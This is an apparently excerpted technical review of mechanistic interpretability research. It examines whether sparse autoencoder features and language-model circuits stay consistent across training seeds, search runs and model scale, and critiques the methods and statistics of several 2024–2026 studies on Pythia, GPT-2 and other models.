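Researchers can't yet read a large language model's whole algorithm from its weights, as they can for networks trained on modular addition. They instead use automated tools to break its activations into features or search for circuits, and these tools add variation of their own. Two analyses can disagree because the models were trained from different seeds or because the tool ran with a different seed, inputs or settings. Only the models' seeds create differences between the trained networks, and the variation from the tool sets the noise level for measuring those differences.

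Suppose the circuits found in two models trained from different seeds overlap by 40%. The models probably differ if two searches of the same model find circuits that overlap by 90%. But if those circuits overlap by only 42%, the difference in seeds explains almost none of the disagreement.

### Autoencoders trained twice on one model

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them by rebuilding each activation vector x from a few directions in a long list:

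x̂ = D·TopK(E·x + e) + b

Each row of E computes the score of one latent, which is an item in the list. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and e and b are adjustable offsets. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖². If a latent is active mainly on percentage signs, researchers treat its direction as the model's feature for percentage signs.

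Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether this method finds one definite set of features. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using eight billion tokens. They kept the model, the data and the data order the same and changed only the SAE's starting weights. They then matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by their rows in E and once by their columns in D. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave the same pair, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

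On Pythia-160M, only 42% of the SAE features were shared across seeds. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where both of the paper's authors work, gives 53% for an apparently identical experiment on Pythia-160M. Neither the paper nor the post explains the difference.

Adding more seeds slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Latents that recurred in every SAE tended to be active more often, but many that did not recur in every SAE still seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly accurately when the latent was active. The latent matched to it in the second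 SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

Overlap also fell as the number of latents or k increased, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs, an older type that penalises total activation, were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents recurred, but they used smaller SAEs of this older type.

Two equally good SAEs can share no features. Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle, and an SAE has three latents but can use only one at a time. The latents' directions can be 0°, 120° and 240°, or 60°, 180° and 300°. Both sets give the same reconstruction error, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is cos 60° = 0.5, so no feature counts as shared. Paulo and Belrose mention features of this kind, which no single direction can represent, as one possible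 cause of the disagreement between SAEs.

Even if two models were identical, SAEs trained on them with different seeds would still differ in more than half of their features under these settings. A latent's absence from the second model's SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

### One autoencoder on several models

Applying the same SAE to several models avoids this problem because only the model changes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) does this with nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds, and with a two-layer transformer with 104,448 weights that learns to check bracket sequences.

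McCann trained an SAE on each Pythia model and found that an SAE trained on one model usually failed to reconstruct another model's activations, even though the models looked alike by the usual comparison. That comparison matches each column of D in one SAE to the most similar column in another model's SAE. In the middle layers, the average best cosine similarity was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann measured reconstruction with explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. The mean across pairs of models ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer, and was negative from the third layer onwards.

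McCann's explanation is that the models represent the same features in rotated coordinates. As described earlier, one can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing its function, so training has little reason to choose the same orientation each time. To find the rotation, he ran the same text through both models and collected their activations in matrices A0 and AN. He then chose the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

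‖AN·R − A0‖²

After this rotation, the first model's SAE reconstructed the other model's activations with an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99.

He also claims that R is indistinguishable from a rotation drawn uniformly at random. His first test uses the distance between R and the identity matrix I. For any orthogonal matrix with d rows,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2 × 512) = 32. The measured average was 31.99. In the second test, McCann compared the angles through which R turns different planes with the angles for random rotations, and found no detectable difference.

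A matrix can pass these tests without being random. For example, the matrix that moves every entry of a 512-entry vector one place along, and the last to the front, is at a distance of exactly 32 from the identity and has perfectly evenly spread angles. McCann ruled out a simple reordering of entries, since the nearest one was hardly closer to R than the identity was, but other highly structured matrices could pass.

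The high cosine similarities are a bigger problem for McCann's account. If one model's activations are a random rotation of another's, the directions that rebuild them should be rotated too. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 4,096 random ones has a cosine similarity of about 0.16, far below 0.9. McCann says that the columns of D agree while E reads from a rotated frame, but this describes the discrepancy without explaining it.

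McCann's SAEs may match because they barely moved from a common starting point. He trained them on only 65,536 tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Paulo and Belrose used, and he doesn't state their starting seeds. If all the SAEs began with the same D, their columns could match regardless of what the models had learned. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about a study of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same seed. Repeating McCann's comparison with a different seed for each SAE would test this explanation.

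Good reconstruction after rotation is also weaker evidence of common features than it seems. In the bracket model, the SAE reconstructed random Gaussian vectors with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when their mean and covariance matched those of the real activations. It reconstructed rotated activations from other seeds only slightly better, at 0.976 to 0.990. The SAE can therefore reconstruct another model's activations without identifying any features in them.

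A more useful test is whether each latent is active on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation therefore recovers part of what the models share, but these figures don't support McCann's opening claim that the models compute the same function in coordinates that differ only by a rotation.

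McCann also says in his abstract that the rotation transfers steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. But his steering experiments used unrotated vectors. Three vectors from one Pythia model disturbed other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed that model's own outputs. This is a good reason not to copy vectors between models unchanged, but it doesn't show that rotating them would work.

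### Circuits across training and scale

Much of the evidence on circuits comes from indirect object identification, a task in which a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studies this task and three others in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The other tasks are choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

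They searched for circuits at checkpoints throughout training on 300 billion tokens. They used a program to estimate how much each connection between components mattered, then to search for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

The components changed while performance stayed about the same. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after 30 billion. Another head specialised in finding the next item in a sequence, but lost this role towards the end of training, just as a head in a later layer gained it.

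The algorithm for choosing the name seemed more stable. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others pass on this information, and a last group copies "Mary" or lowers the score of "John". For each of these three steps, the researchers disabled the heads responsible and compared the effect with that of disabling every component that could have contributed. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it did not change suddenly when individual heads swapped roles. Larger models used a similar algorithm, although the one in Pythia-160M lacked a type of head found in the others.

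This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the components implementing it change. But at each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues chose the heads that passed tests for the known roles, so they were likely to find the algorithm they were looking for. A ratio of 50% is also consistent with other mechanisms working alongside it. The researchers warn that harder tasks may allow more algorithms.

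The study varied training time and model size, not the seed. Models of different sizes can't have the same starting weights, so the similarity between sizes suggests that the algorithm doesn't depend on one particular set of them. However, all the models came from one family and learned from the same data.

McCann compared seeds directly in a small set of bracket networks. Four networks used the trained input and output weights of a fifth but learned everything in between from their own starting weights. All five gave nearly identical outputs. McCann then aligned the networks and disabled ten components one at a time. The damage in each of the four networks correlated with the damage in the fifth at only 0.52 to 0.69. A component that was important in one network could matter much less in another, though these correlations are rough estimates because each covers only ten components.

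### Several circuits in one model

Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits in toy networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for multiple valid circuits in GPT-2.

They searched for sheaves, circuits that can do the task on their own when every connection outside them carries zero. Their program gives each connection a number that determines how likely the connection is to be kept. It adjusts these numbers to find a small set of connections that can do the task, while making the rest of the model fail at it. After finding one sheaf, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that sheaf's connections.

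For the task of choosing the name, this produced two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both had 100% accuracy, but they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1% of all the connections in at least one of the two. For pairs of sheaves on eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

The sheaves share twice as many connections as random sets of the same sizes would, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Two random sets would share about 46 of the roughly 32,500 possible connections in their analysis of GPT-2. The evidence for a common core is stronger in a larger set of 20 sheaves, which averaged 929 connections each. Eleven connections appeared in all 20, whereas random selection would almost never produce even one. With only these 11 connections, the model got more than 90% of the examples right.

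Three of the 11 connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first feed-forward layer, then to the values of a head in a late layer, and from there to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two cut accuracy from 100% to about 31%. The paper correctly concludes that no individual connection is indispensable, but the full model clearly depends on this route.

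The three-connection sheaf also shows why a circuit that works alone may differ from what the model normally does. The head's queries and keys receive no information from the text, so the head must spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. It could still solve the task by counting, because the wrong name appears twice and the right one once. Counting would be cruder than the three-step algorithm in Pythia, even though both give the same answers.

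Chen and colleagues argue against a common core by splitting the task by the order of the names. They found accurate sheaves without the three connections for each order separately, while such sheaves averaged only 52.3% accuracy on the whole task. But when the order is fixed, the right answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

Other search methods also find circuits with low overlap. ACDC removes connections one by one if they hardly affect the output, and it found a different circuit when it tested the heads of a layer in a different order. With Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between circuits for the name task was 6.4% when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the differences between circuits therefore come from using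 a lenient test.

The paper's theoretical argument explains why lenient tests have this effect. Suppose six connections each add 1 to the right name's lead, and any positive lead gives the right answer. A circuit with three of them produces a lead of 3, and so does a circuit with the other three. The two circuits share no connections, even though the model uses all six. Real models have thousands of connections, so many different subsets can have nearly the same total effect.

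### Different connections, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits perform different functions. They used a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence of words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, the group used ACDC to extract three circuits from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total, with a fresh sample of words for each extraction.

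The table gives the average overlap between circuits from the same model.

| Model | Same frequency band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Circuits extracted from different word-frequency bands overlapped by at most 0.032 less than circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band, so most of the disagreement was already present between repeated extractions. A researcher who extracted one circuit from rare words and one from common words in Pythia-1.4B would find an overlap of about 0.37 and might conclude that the model handles the two differently.

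The group started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added those found in only one. The average accuracy gain on the other four conditions was 97% of the gain on that one in Pythia-1.4B and 81% in Pythia-70M, so the added connections helped with copying in general. Connections found in most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

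The group also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the models used different components for each rule. Their method detected this difference, so the lack of a detected difference between frequency bands is some evidence that none exists. A smaller experiment on verb agreement gave similar results to the copying task.

These experiments are strong evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but weaker evidence for a single copying mechanism, because any general method of copying would work on every frequency band. The best support for a single mechanism is that the circuits consistently contained the heads already known to copy repeated sequences. Most of the connections that varied involved heads that have diffuse attention or attend to the first token.

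### Groups of neurons and other questions

Other evidence comes from changing a small group of units. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three language models, each with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate fact is that the main character is Simba, and the answer is Scar.

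For each question, one researcher chose 12 feed-forward units and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the main character. This made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar" for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of 12 random units never had this effect. Because 12 units have only 4,096 subsets, he could test them all.

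Changing the answer rarely required the whole group of units. For the Lion King question, four units were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no units in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

These subsets may not be separate mechanisms. The units' effects were mostly additive, and such pairs were more common when the model had little confidence in its original answer. If the effects added exactly, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer only if the whole group's effect was more than twice the model's original margin, a condition that is easier to meet when the margin is small. The number of "circuits" therefore depends on how much it takes to change the answer, as well as on how the model works.

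Each group had almost the same effect on rephrased versions of its question, but much less on other questions. In Qwen, the median effect was 1.52 times the margin on the original question and 0.18 times the margin on other questions. Yavuz measured this transfer between questions within one model, so we can't infer from it whether corresponding units exist under another seed. Yavuz also found that a group can transfer well without containing relevant information. In a smaller Qwen model, setting 12 units to zero affected every question about capital cities, but the units' activations were nearly the same for all the questions, and swapping those activations between questions changed almost nothing.

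### One mechanism in different parts, or no single circuit

The studies of circuits in one model show that, for the tasks and tests they used, more than one list of connections qualifies as a circuit. In that sense, GPT-2 has no single circuit for choosing a name. This doesn't show that the model has several algorithms, because Chen and colleagues compared which connections their sheaves use and how well the sheaves perform, but not what they compute at each step. Two sheaves with 4% overlap might be different samples from one large mechanism, as in the example with six connections, or they might solve the task in different ways.

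The view that different parts implement the same mechanism fits the copying results well. It also fits Pythia's name task, where heads changed roles but the three steps remained. The view is less certain for more complex tasks, and it depends on how coarsely one describes the mechanism. For example, "find the repeated name and choose the other" describes both the three-step algorithm and counting, but the two methods would respond differently if one name appeared three times and the other twice.

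To measure the effect of the model's seed, researchers would extract several circuits from each of several models, match the heads, and compare the overlap between models with the overlap within each one. Published figures for repeated extractions from the same model give a rough ceiling on the overlap between models. With the copying task and ACDC settings used by Bayat Makou and colleagues, even two identical copies of Pythia-410M would have an overlap of only about 0.45. Repeating the search on new examples could therefore lower the measured overlap from 1 to 0.45 at the start of a low-loss path between two Pythia-410M models, before the weights had changed.
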